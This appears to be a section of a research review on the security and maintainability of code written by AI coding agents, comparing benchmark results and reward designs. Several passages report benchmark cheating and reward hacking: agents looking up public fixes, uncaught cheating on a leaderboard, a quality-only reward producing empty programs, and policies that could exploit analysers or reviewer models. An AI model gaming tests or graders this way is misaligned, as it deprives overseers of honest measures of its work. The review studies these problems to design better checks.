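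*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing web backends from scratch. A backend is the part of an application that runs on a server and answers requests. The benchmark combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to get 392 tasks. It runs functional tests on each finished server and then attacks it. A SQL injection attack, for example, could send the hostile string that made program A reveal every phone number. In the original evaluation, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct backends for 62% of tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

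A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Likewise, a program that passes both test suites in a SusVibes task may still have vulnerabilities that the handful of security tests don't cover.

The choice of tasks also makes a large difference. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on two sets of tasks, one of backends resembling those in BaxBench and one built from past fixes with the SusVibes method. On the backends, 33.7% of the model's programs passed the functional tests and 18.5% passed both the functional and security tests, so 55% of the working programs were secure. On the tasks built from past fixes, 58.3% passed the functional tests and 13.3% passed both, so 23% of the working programs were secure.

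Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer first implemented with a vulnerability, so the benchmark offers far more chances to make security mistakes than ordinary programming does. Zhao and colleagues write that users who accept code once it passes functional tests will leave vulnerabilities in the project around 80% of the time. That estimate is fair for tasks like these, but not for coding in general.

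### Results up to October 2026

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The best combination that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks. It passed both the functional and the security tests on 11.8% of tasks, so 20.7% of the programs that worked also passed the security tests.

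Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks and ranks commercial agents. Endor Labs sells security tools for such agents. The table below combines its results up to May 2026 with later ones from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). It covers Anthropic's models in the Claude Code harness and OpenAI's in Codex. The joint pass rate is the share of tasks on which a program passes both suites. The last column is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate.

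| Model | Tested | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of passing programs | Tasks with working but insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Feb 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 69.8% | 12.3% | 17.6% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Feb 2026 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mar 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% | 67.6% |
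| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | by Sep 2026 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | by Sep 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 41.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 35.8% | 40.2% |
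| GPT-5.6 Sol | by Sep 2026 | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 48.0% |

Anthropic's models got better at writing working code before they got better at writing secure code. Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the functional pass rate rose from 45% to 78%, but the share of working solutions that were secure stayed at about 14%. As a result, the share of tasks that ended in working but insecure code rose from 39% to 68%. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the functional pass rate fell slightly, and the share of working solutions that were secure tripled.

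Fable 5.1 produced 156 programs that passed the functional tests, and 67 of them were secure, a much higher share than Sonnet 4's. But Fable 5.1 fails the functional tests on so few tasks that it still produces working but insecure code on half of all the tasks, more than Sonnet 4 did.

Haynes notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are within 1.4 points of each other in the share of their passing programs that are secure, and suggests that the limit may lie in the problem rather than in either model. The samples are too small to support this. Fable 5.1 had only 156 passing programs, so its true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 51%.

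The original fixes for these tasks are public, so an agent can score well by remembering one or looking it up. Wang and colleagues found that their agents often searched online for these fixes, and blocked those searches. Compagna removes credit for solutions that an agent recalled or copied. Without that correction, Opus 5 would have a functional pass rate of 92.2% and a joint pass rate of 46.4%, which would raise its secure share from 44% to 50%. Compagna also leaves out a few tasks whose security tests require details that an agent would be very unlikely to guess. Endor Labs has corrected earlier scores after finding kinds of cheating that its checks had missed, so small differences between rows of the table mean little.

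*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (October 2026) reports a higher functional pass rate than any in the table. GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness met the functional criterion on 93.01% of the 186 SusVibes tasks and the joint criterion on 28.49%, a secure share of 30.6%. The same model scored 54.30% and 17.74% in SWE-agent (a share of 32.7%), and 59.14% and 14.52% in Claude Code (24.6%). Across the three harnesses, the functional rate varied by 39 points but the secure share by only eight. The 93% figure is a little inflated because the scoring rule allows some failed tests on each task. On average, GPT-5.4's solutions in OpenCode passed 87% of the functional test cases.

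The harness made a similar difference to Fable 5's secure share, which was 40% in Cursor and 32% in Claude Code. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a functional pass rate of 72.6% and a joint rate of 29% for the model in Cursor.

Audits of real applications avoid the bias in how SusVibes selects its tasks. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 publicly deployed web applications, drawn at random from a collection in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications and 1,186 vulnerabilities in total, about two-thirds of them of high or critical severity. But a whole application has many more chances for error than a single feature, and the researchers did not audit comparable applications written by people.

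### What agents do differently when their code is secure

Wang and colleagues compared the trajectories of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes. A trajectory is the record of everything an agent wrote and ran while working on a task. They looked for three kinds of behavior:

- planning, where the agent identifies a specific risk and decides how to respond
- coding, where it adds a protection to the program
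- testing, where it writes or runs a check for a security problem

A behavior counted as relevant only if it addressed the same security property as the original developers' fix. On tasks where both models wrote working code, the less secure model, Qwen, was less than half as likely as the other to plan and test for the hidden risk.

They then calculated two sets of correlations. For the first, they measured how much the models differed on each shared task, both in a behavior and in whether their code was secure. A positive correlation means that GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage in security tended to occur on the same tasks as its advantage in that behavior. The second set compares the secure and insecure solutions among 166 working ones by GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Brackets show 95% intervals.

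| Relevant behavior | Differences between the models | GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.497 | 0.285 (0.111 to 0.443) |
| Coding | 0.652 | 0.469 (0.297 to 0.612) |
| Testing | 0.186 | 0.199 (0.010 to 0.359) |

The correlations for coding are the highest but the least surprising, since passing the security tests mostly requires adding the right protection. The correlations for planning are more informative because planning comes before the code. Testing has a weak correlation of 0.199, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in outcomes.

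Wang and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.194) between testing and secure code when they counted every security check, relevant or not. They warn against concluding that irrelevant testing does harm, because task difficulty could produce the same pattern. A task with many possible dangers might prompt more checks and also be harder to get right.

The positive correlations have the same weakness. If a risk is easy to spot, an agent is likely both to mention it in its plan and to write secure code, even if the plan contributes nothing. An agent that has partly memorized the historical fix would also appear to plan well. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the trajectories, including its own, although the researchers withheld the models' names and the test results when it judged which behaviors were relevant. Finding out whether planning makes code safer would require an experiment that makes agents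 plan and measures how the security of their code changes.

### Warning the agent about security

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. Their standard prompt already contained a general reminder to consider security. In one variation, the agent first had to pick the weaknesses most relevant to the task from a list of CWE types, then write the code with those in mind. In another, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task's security tests targeted.

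| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 20.7% |
| Agent identifies the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29.0% |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27.3% |

When the agent identified the risks itself, the share of its working programs that were secure rose by more than eight points. The number of programs that were both working and secure rose from 22 to 27 out of 186 tasks, while the total number of working programs fell from 106 to 93. Much of the rise in the share therefore came from having fewer insecure programs that worked. The gain of five tasks could also be due to chance.

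Zhao and colleagues suggest that the warning makes the agent better at defending against attacks but can also distract it from the feature it is supposed to build, so some programs that worked and were secure under the general reminder stopped working.

The agent was not very good at identifying risks. It chose about seven types of weakness per task, when the average task had 1.1, and it still missed 44% of the correct types for its working but insecure programs. But this can't be the main obstacle, because telling the agent the correct type raised the number of working, secure programs to only 28.

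More specific hints improve security more. Wang and colleagues wrote hints at four levels of detail for their training tasks. Naming the type of weakness barely helped, but the most detailed hints, which included inputs that would trigger the flaw and the correct response to them, helped significantly more. The researchers conclude that the hard part is turning a general category of weakness into a concrete threat to the code being written. A user who could supply such detailed hints would already have done much of the work of identifying that threat.

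Prompts may do more when an agent builds an application from scratch. Deng and colleagues found that the two most effective measures they tried were asking for production-ready software and using a harness designed for security, though neither eliminated the vulnerabilities.

### Whether the reward is to blame

A developer could run SusVibes on one model saved before and after reinforcement learning. None of these studies makes that comparison with a test-only reward, and a finished model might write insecure code for at least three other reasons.

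Coding models may have learned to write insecure code from people, since public code contains many vulnerabilities and a model trained to predict that code will pick up the habits behind them. Kadam describes two experiments with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the 1,689 programs it generated in risky situations were vulnerable. Asare and colleagues gave it situations in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, and it reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the fix. Copilot appeared in 2021, the year before CodeRL, so training on test results is unlikely to have caused these vulnerabilities. The models in REAL also wrote many insecure working programs before their test-only training began.

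Habits learned from public code explain the differences between models less well. The models in the table presumably learned from much of the same code, yet their secure shares range from 12% to 44%. Public code also includes the fixes, as the recalled solutions show.

Agents may also write insecure code because the requests in SusVibes deliberately leave out the security requirement. An agent that builds only what the user asked for may be following instructions correctly. If that omission were the whole explanation, naming the type of weakness should have closed much of the gap, but it added only six secure working programs.

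The agent may also lack the skill to write secure code. One hard task involved a bug in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. When a program copied parts of an array back into the same array, the compiler wrote the new length before it had finished copying the data. Later safety checks relied on the wrong length and allowed access to memory outside the array. The solution is to copy the data before writing the length, but the ordinary tests pass either way. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 spent about 90 turns reading the compiler's code before it wrote anything, and that no other agent on the leaderboard solved the task. The original programmers had missed the problem too. On every SusVibes task, the original human version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, so this pattern can be explained without reference to training rewards.

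If skill is the main problem, security should improve as models become more capable. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that it does, although the best agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. Part of such an improvement can come simply from more programs working. The joint pass rate counts only programs that both work and are secure, so it rises with the functional pass rate even when the share of working programs that are secure stays constant. This happened between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, when the joint pass rate rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

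The secure share is a better test, and the evidence from it is mixed. Across the 21 combinations of model and harness on Endor Labs' leaderboard from February to May 2026, the correlation between the functional pass rate and the secure share is close to zero (about −0.1). Zhao and colleagues compared four models on tasks that all four had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at writing working code, had the highest secure share at 30.4%. Its more capable successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had 21.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 18.3%. Zhao and colleagues take the difference between the two Gemini models as a sign that current training for reasoning improves function more than security. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any harness and the two models may differ in many ways besides that training.

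The models of late 2026 are better on both counts. Greater skill could explain this, but so could a decision by their developers to start rewarding secure code or to train on more examples of it. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

These results make one version of the case against test-only rewards unlikely. If training on tests regularly made large models lose secure coding habits, as it did in REAL's SafeSQL runs, the secure share should have fallen as functional pass rates climbed. In Anthropic's models it held steady and then rose. A weaker version remains possible, in which models start reinforcement learning with insecure habits from human code and the reward does nothing to correct them. Consistent with this, the idealized update predicts more working programs on any one task, with the same fraction of them insecure. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6 show this pattern, but they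 are separate models, and their developer could have made other changes between them.

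## Maintainability: measuring it and rewarding it

An attacker's input can expose an insecure program during training, but code that is hard to change causes no trouble until somebody has to change it, after the model has already received its reward.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, give an example. A C++ project needs a function called `LOG_WARNING` that every part of the program will use to print warnings, some of them several lines long. Here are two ways to use it, in simplified form:

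```cpp
// Version 1
LOG_WARNING() << "Removing identifiers.\n"
              << "Some tools may reject the result.\n";

// Version 2
LOG_WARNING() << "Removing identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version. Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's behavior can distinguish them. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, version 1 still works, while version 2 puts the first line of each warning in the file and the rest on the screen. The maintainer then has to find and fix every place where this happens.

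A test-only reward depends only on the present request, so it can't measure how much work version 2 will take, which depends on a request that nobody has made yet. Training in real repositories doesn't fix this. The agent works on code that other people designed, which may make its own task easier, but the episode ends before anyone builds on what it wrote. Long episodes are a partial exception, because an agent that revises its work several times before submitting it may be slowed down by its own bad design. Even then, bad design affects the reward only through the changes that the agent makes itself.

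### Making agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when agents have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. (Slop is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.) Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches for structural patterns, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version will have to rewrite a lot of code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

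At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and its own files from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, and the tests stay hidden, so the agent gets no hints about a good internal design. A strict solution has to pass every test for the current and all earlier checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code branches. Each function f has a mass that depends on its complexity and on its length in lines of source code (SLOC):

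$$\operatorname{mass}(f)=CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{Erosion}=\frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\operatorname{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\operatorname{mass}(f)}$$

Suppose a search tool has three functions with complexities of 3, 4 and 5 and lengths of 9, 16 and 25 lines. Their masses are 9, 16 and 25, and erosion is zero because no function exceeds the limit. The agent then has to support two more languages. If it adds branches to the largest function, bringing it to a complexity of 15 and a length of 100 lines, that function's mass becomes 150 out of a total of 175, and erosion rises to 0.86. If it writes two new functions instead, each with a complexity of 5 and a length of 36 lines, the total mass is 110 and erosion stays at zero.

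The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity}=\frac{|\text{flagged lines}\cup\text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

The flagged lines match at least one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. If a 200-line program has 40 flagged lines and 30 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

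Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models with a prompt that told them only to solve the task. Erosion rose in 77% of the trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function that had 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint. By the eighth and last, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, or about 18 times the mass by the formula above. The agent had replaced the standard library's tool for reading command-line options with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Copying of this kind accounts for most of the growth in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns barely changed.

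### What the two scores leave open

Agents' pass rate on core tests also fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems went on, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem.

Bad code might cause the decline, but later checkpoints also involve more code and more requirements, so some decline would probably occur however well the agent had designed its program. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicts the pass rate and cost at the next. Its correlation with the next pass rate is practically zero (−0.018), and its correlation with the next cost is 0.167. The number of lines in the program predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Changing the complexity limit or the weight given to length did not make erosion a much better predictor.

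This is a serious weakness in erosion as a measure of maintainability, at least when agents maintain the code. People may struggle with a 240-line function that an agent handles easily, but SlopCodeBench does not test how well human programmers can extend the agents' code.

It does include a comparison with code from 473 Python repositories on GitHub, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each repository. In the table, a step is one checkpoint for an agent and the interval between two sampled commits for a repository.

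| | Agents | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rises | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rises | 75.5% | 68% |

Levels differ greatly between the agents' programs and the repositories, and the repositories' averages are similar across all four popularity groups. Growth rates are harder to compare because every checkpoint adds substantial new features, while a commit may not. Verbosity also rises nearly as often in the repositories as in the agents' programs, but by less.

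The comparison lacks human solutions to the same 36 problems. Most of the agents' programs are small tools written quickly to a specification, while the repositories are projects that people have maintained, sometimes for decades. A programmer with two hours to build the same search tool might also write a bloated `main` function. A high score also does not always indicate neglect. The widely used machine-learning library `transformers` has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

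Orlanski and colleagues could also compare commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 of the repositories, which gives some indication of how ordinary projects have changed since AI assistants became common. The median repository's verbosity rose by 0.002 and its erosion by 0.014, and 59% of the repositories became more eroded. The researchers call this consistent with a small increase in slop. However, erosion was already rising in human projects, and 0.014 is less than three steps' worth of growth at the usual rate, so ordinary ageing could explain the increase. The data also don't identify which commits involved AI. Isolating its effect would require comparing projects that adopted AI tools with similar projects that did not, over the same period.

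### Newer models, more effort and better prompts

Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, publishes a leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, with scores for more recent models. The table combines some of these scores with results from the original study. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and "xhigh" is above "high".

| Model | Effort | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
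|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 9.2% | 0.70 | $2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 9.7% | 0.75 | $3.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 8.2% | 0.76 | $2.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | xhigh | 13.3% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | xhigh | 12.8% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | high | 9.7% | 0.73 | $0.85 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | high | 11.2% | 0.64 | $0.66 |
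| GPT 5.4 | high | 10.7% | 0.51 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.5 | high | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | xhigh | 13.3% | 0.75 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | xhigh | 16.3% | 0.56 | $3.87 |

Some newer models do better than their predecessors and others do worse. Erosion rose from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 and fell steadily from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5. Both GPT-6 models did worse than GPT 5.5, even with more effort.

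Reasoning effort matters about as much as the choice of model. When Opus 5.5 reasons more, its erosion falls from 0.70 to 0.50, but it costs four times as much and its strict solve rate falls slightly. The same trained model can therefore produce quite different code, so a score at one effort level does not describe the model at every level. GPT-6 Sol, however, hardly responds to extra effort.

A prompt can change the code even more. Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists things to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt, which instructs the agent to plan before writing and tidy up afterwards.

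| Model | Prompt | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | solve only | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT 5.4 | solve only | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT 5.5 | solve only | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
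| | plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, below the average for human repositories. These models can evidently write flatter code but don't unless asked. By contrast, naming the type of security weakness did little to help agents avoid it. However, some of the gain from the anti-slop prompt may come from telling the model how the benchmark will score it, because the prompt names several things the benchmark counts, including oversized functions and variables used only once.

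The prompts mostly lowered the starting point. Quality still got worse from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate, except that with the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 improved over the course of a problem. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1% and tended to lower the strict solve rate. GPT 5.5's rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of 11 checkpoints out of 196, which could partly be chance.

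### What maintainers reject

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, can judge a change more directly than a formula can measure it. In open-source development, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers to review AI-written changes to their own projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest).

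The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate on average. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

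Maintainability explains only part of this gap. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and these included poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. Better tests could have caught many of the last two kinds of fault. The mix of faults also varied by model. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

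METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model was Sonnet 4.5, so the figures describe agents from 2024 and 2025. METR also found that merge rates improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test results, but this difference was smaller and not statistically significant among models that were the best of their time.

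Later benchmarks suggest that a gap remains. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* scores solutions on whether they work and separately on "taste", which includes avoiding unnecessary changes and fitting in with the existing code. On its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 solves 61.8% of the tasks, but only 39.3% when its solutions must also meet the standard for taste. GPT-6 Astra scores 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions therefore fail the taste standard. However, the judge compares each solution with a reference solution, so it may mark down a good design that differs from the reference.

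### Rewarding an analyser's score

The simplest way to make a reward cover maintainability is to add the output of a static analyser. Robeyns and Aitchison did this with their combined analyser, which looks for security, performance and reliability problems as well as code that is hard to maintain. They give each finding a weight, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault, and turn the sum of the weights W into a score:

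$$r_{\text{quality}}=\frac{1}{1+W}$$

A program without findings scores 1. One minor fault (weight 1) halves the score, and one critical fault reduces it to 0.09. The full reward is

$$r=0.2\,r_{\text{format}}+0.3\,r_{\text{correct}}+0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

where the first term checks that the model presents its code properly and the second is the share of tests that the program passes.

These weights can give a broken program a higher reward than a working one. A properly formatted program that fails every test but has no findings scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has one medium-weight fault (2.5) scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. If a GRPO group contains only these two programs, training will favor the one that fails.

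Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 Python problems they had generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also trained a control version of each model without the quality term and compared the two versions on validation problems.

| Model | Quality score, control → quality reward | Test score, control → quality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
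| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

The quality score rose in every model. The researchers conclude that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's test score fell by more than a quarter. The reward weights may have contributed to this drop, because a model that rarely passes tests can earn reward more easily by writing clean code than by writing correct code. Since there is only one figure for each condition, the changes in test scores, including Qwen's gain, could also be due to chance.

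An analyser's score is a proxy signal, an automatic measurement used in place of the property people want. A model can learn to satisfy the analyser without writing better code. Detecting this requires a held-out check, a measurement of the property that isn't used in the reward. Robeyns and Aitchison, unusually, included one. They showed people pairs of solutions, one from the Qwen model trained with the quality reward and one from its control, without saying which was which. People judged the quality-rewarded model's solution to be of higher quality in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval, 71.6% to 84.3%).

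That is good evidence that the reward improved more than the analyser's score. Still, the raters judged how short pieces of code looked and didn't have to modify them. In one example, the model trained with the quality reward leaves out an unused import and adds type annotations, both easy to notice. The quality-trained Qwen also passed more tests, so some raters may have preferred its code because it was more often correct.

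Yao and colleagues used a narrower signal for maintainability, the type checker MyPy. In one of their examples, a function declares a temperature to be text and then tries to divide it by five. The quality reward is 1 if MyPy finds no fault and 0 if it finds any. Their comparison on APPS+ isolates each part of the reward:

| Model size | Reward | Pass tests | Pass MyPy | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
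| 0.5B | none (untrained) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| | tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| | MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| | both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | none (untrained) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| | MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| | both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

At 7B, adding MyPy to the reward raised the joint pass rate from 12% to 62% without reducing correctness. Prompting for maintainable code, without any training, raised the joint rate only from 10.8% to 16.0%. The reward also needs tests. When the smallest model was trained with MyPy alone, nearly all its programs were free of type errors, but almost none worked. In an early experiment on other data, rewarding quality alone led a model to write empty programs and comments, in which an analyser finds no faults.

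Yao and colleagues measured maintainability only with MyPy, which also supplied the reward. Their result therefore shows that the model learned to satisfy MyPy, but not whether people would find its code easier to change. Accurate type annotations help readers, but MyPy also accepts the annotation `Any`, which gives no information about a value's type. A model could score well by using `Any` everywhere without making its code any clearer. MyPy also doesn't check for very long functions or duplicated code.

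A developer could remove the incentive to write clean programs that fail by comparing the analyser's findings only among programs that pass every test. This comparison could be part of the reward, or the model could be trained on pairs of passing programs in which the preferred one has fewer findings. Both methods would still miss any problem the analyser misses. Erosion would be an especially risky signal because it has a sharp cutoff. A function with a complexity of 12 counts in full, but splitting it at an arbitrary point can bring both halves below 10 and reduce the program's erosion to zero, while the reader has to follow the same logic across two functions.

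### Rubrics and reviewer models

A model that reads the code can check things no analyser does, such as whether a change follows a particular project's conventions. FrontierCode shows what a reward based on this kind of review might contain. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for its 150 tasks and marked some as blockers, meaning that they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

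Lu and colleagues check correctness with ordinary tests and automatically limit which files an agent may change and by how much. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where the tests should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault. A language model then reviews code quality against written instructions. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, using the function for every line of a warning is a blocker, so version 2 scores zero even though it behaves correctly.

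When Cognition published FrontierCode in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues did not train a model on the criteria, so FrontierCode does not show what would happen to the criteria if a model were trained on them.

Such a grader is hard to use as a reward for two reasons. The first is that each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours of work. At that rate, criteria for a million tasks, about the number used to train Beam, would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 years of full-time work. A developer would have to let a model write the criteria or use general ones for every project, which would lose much of the project-specific knowledge that makes these rubrics valuable.

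The other is that training searches for weaknesses in a grader far more persistently than an evaluation does. Lu and colleagues have each task's author try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and they ask Devin, Cognition's coding agent, to look for further tricks. That is a sensible precaution, but a training run makes millions of attempts and reinforces whatever works. If the reviewing model gives higher scores to code with confident comments or familiar-looking structure, the policy will probably learn to supply them. A second model with similar biases would be a poor held-out check, because it might reward the same features. Blind review by maintainers, as in METR's study, would be a better check, and it could be limited to a few hundred samples at intervals during training.

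### Rewarding success on later changes

The most direct approach is to bring the later edit into the episode. The model writes a program y₁ for a task, an agent extends it to meet a new request x₂, and the reward for the original program includes the result of the extension:

$$R(y_1)=T_1(y_1)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[T_2(y_2)\big],\qquad y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ext}}(\cdot\mid x_2,y_1)$$

Here T₁ and T₂ are the test results before and after the change, π_ext is the agent that makes the change, and λ sets how much the future counts. The formula closely matches the standard definition of maintainability. The test results after the change measure how effectively someone can modify the code, and subtracting the cost of the change would cover efficiency as well. SlopCodeBench already has the necessary parts, although Orlanski and colleagues use them only for evaluation.

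Such a reward is expensive. If GRPO samples eight programs for a task and an agent tries to extend each one four times, the group takes 40 runs instead of eight. At Opus 5.5's price of $0.99 per checkpoint at medium effort, the cost of the group rises from about $8 to about $40. A developer training its own model would pay for computing instead, but the ratio would be similar. The true ratio would be higher than five, because later checkpoints cost more than early ones. Extending only the programs that pass their first tests, or using a smaller model to extend them, would save some of the cost.

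Noise is a further problem. Suppose an agent can extend a well-designed program 35% of the time and a badly designed one 30% of the time. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 700 attempts on each. Training does not need to settle every comparison, because small differences add up over many tasks, but a weak signal needs many tasks to have much effect.

The near-zero correlation between erosion and the next pass rate suggests that the signal may be very weak for some of the things people dislike in agents' code. If an agent can extend a tangled program nearly as easily as a tidy one, this reward will do little to discourage tangled code. Penalizing the cost of the extension might add pressure, mainly towards shorter programs, because length is the better predictor of cost.

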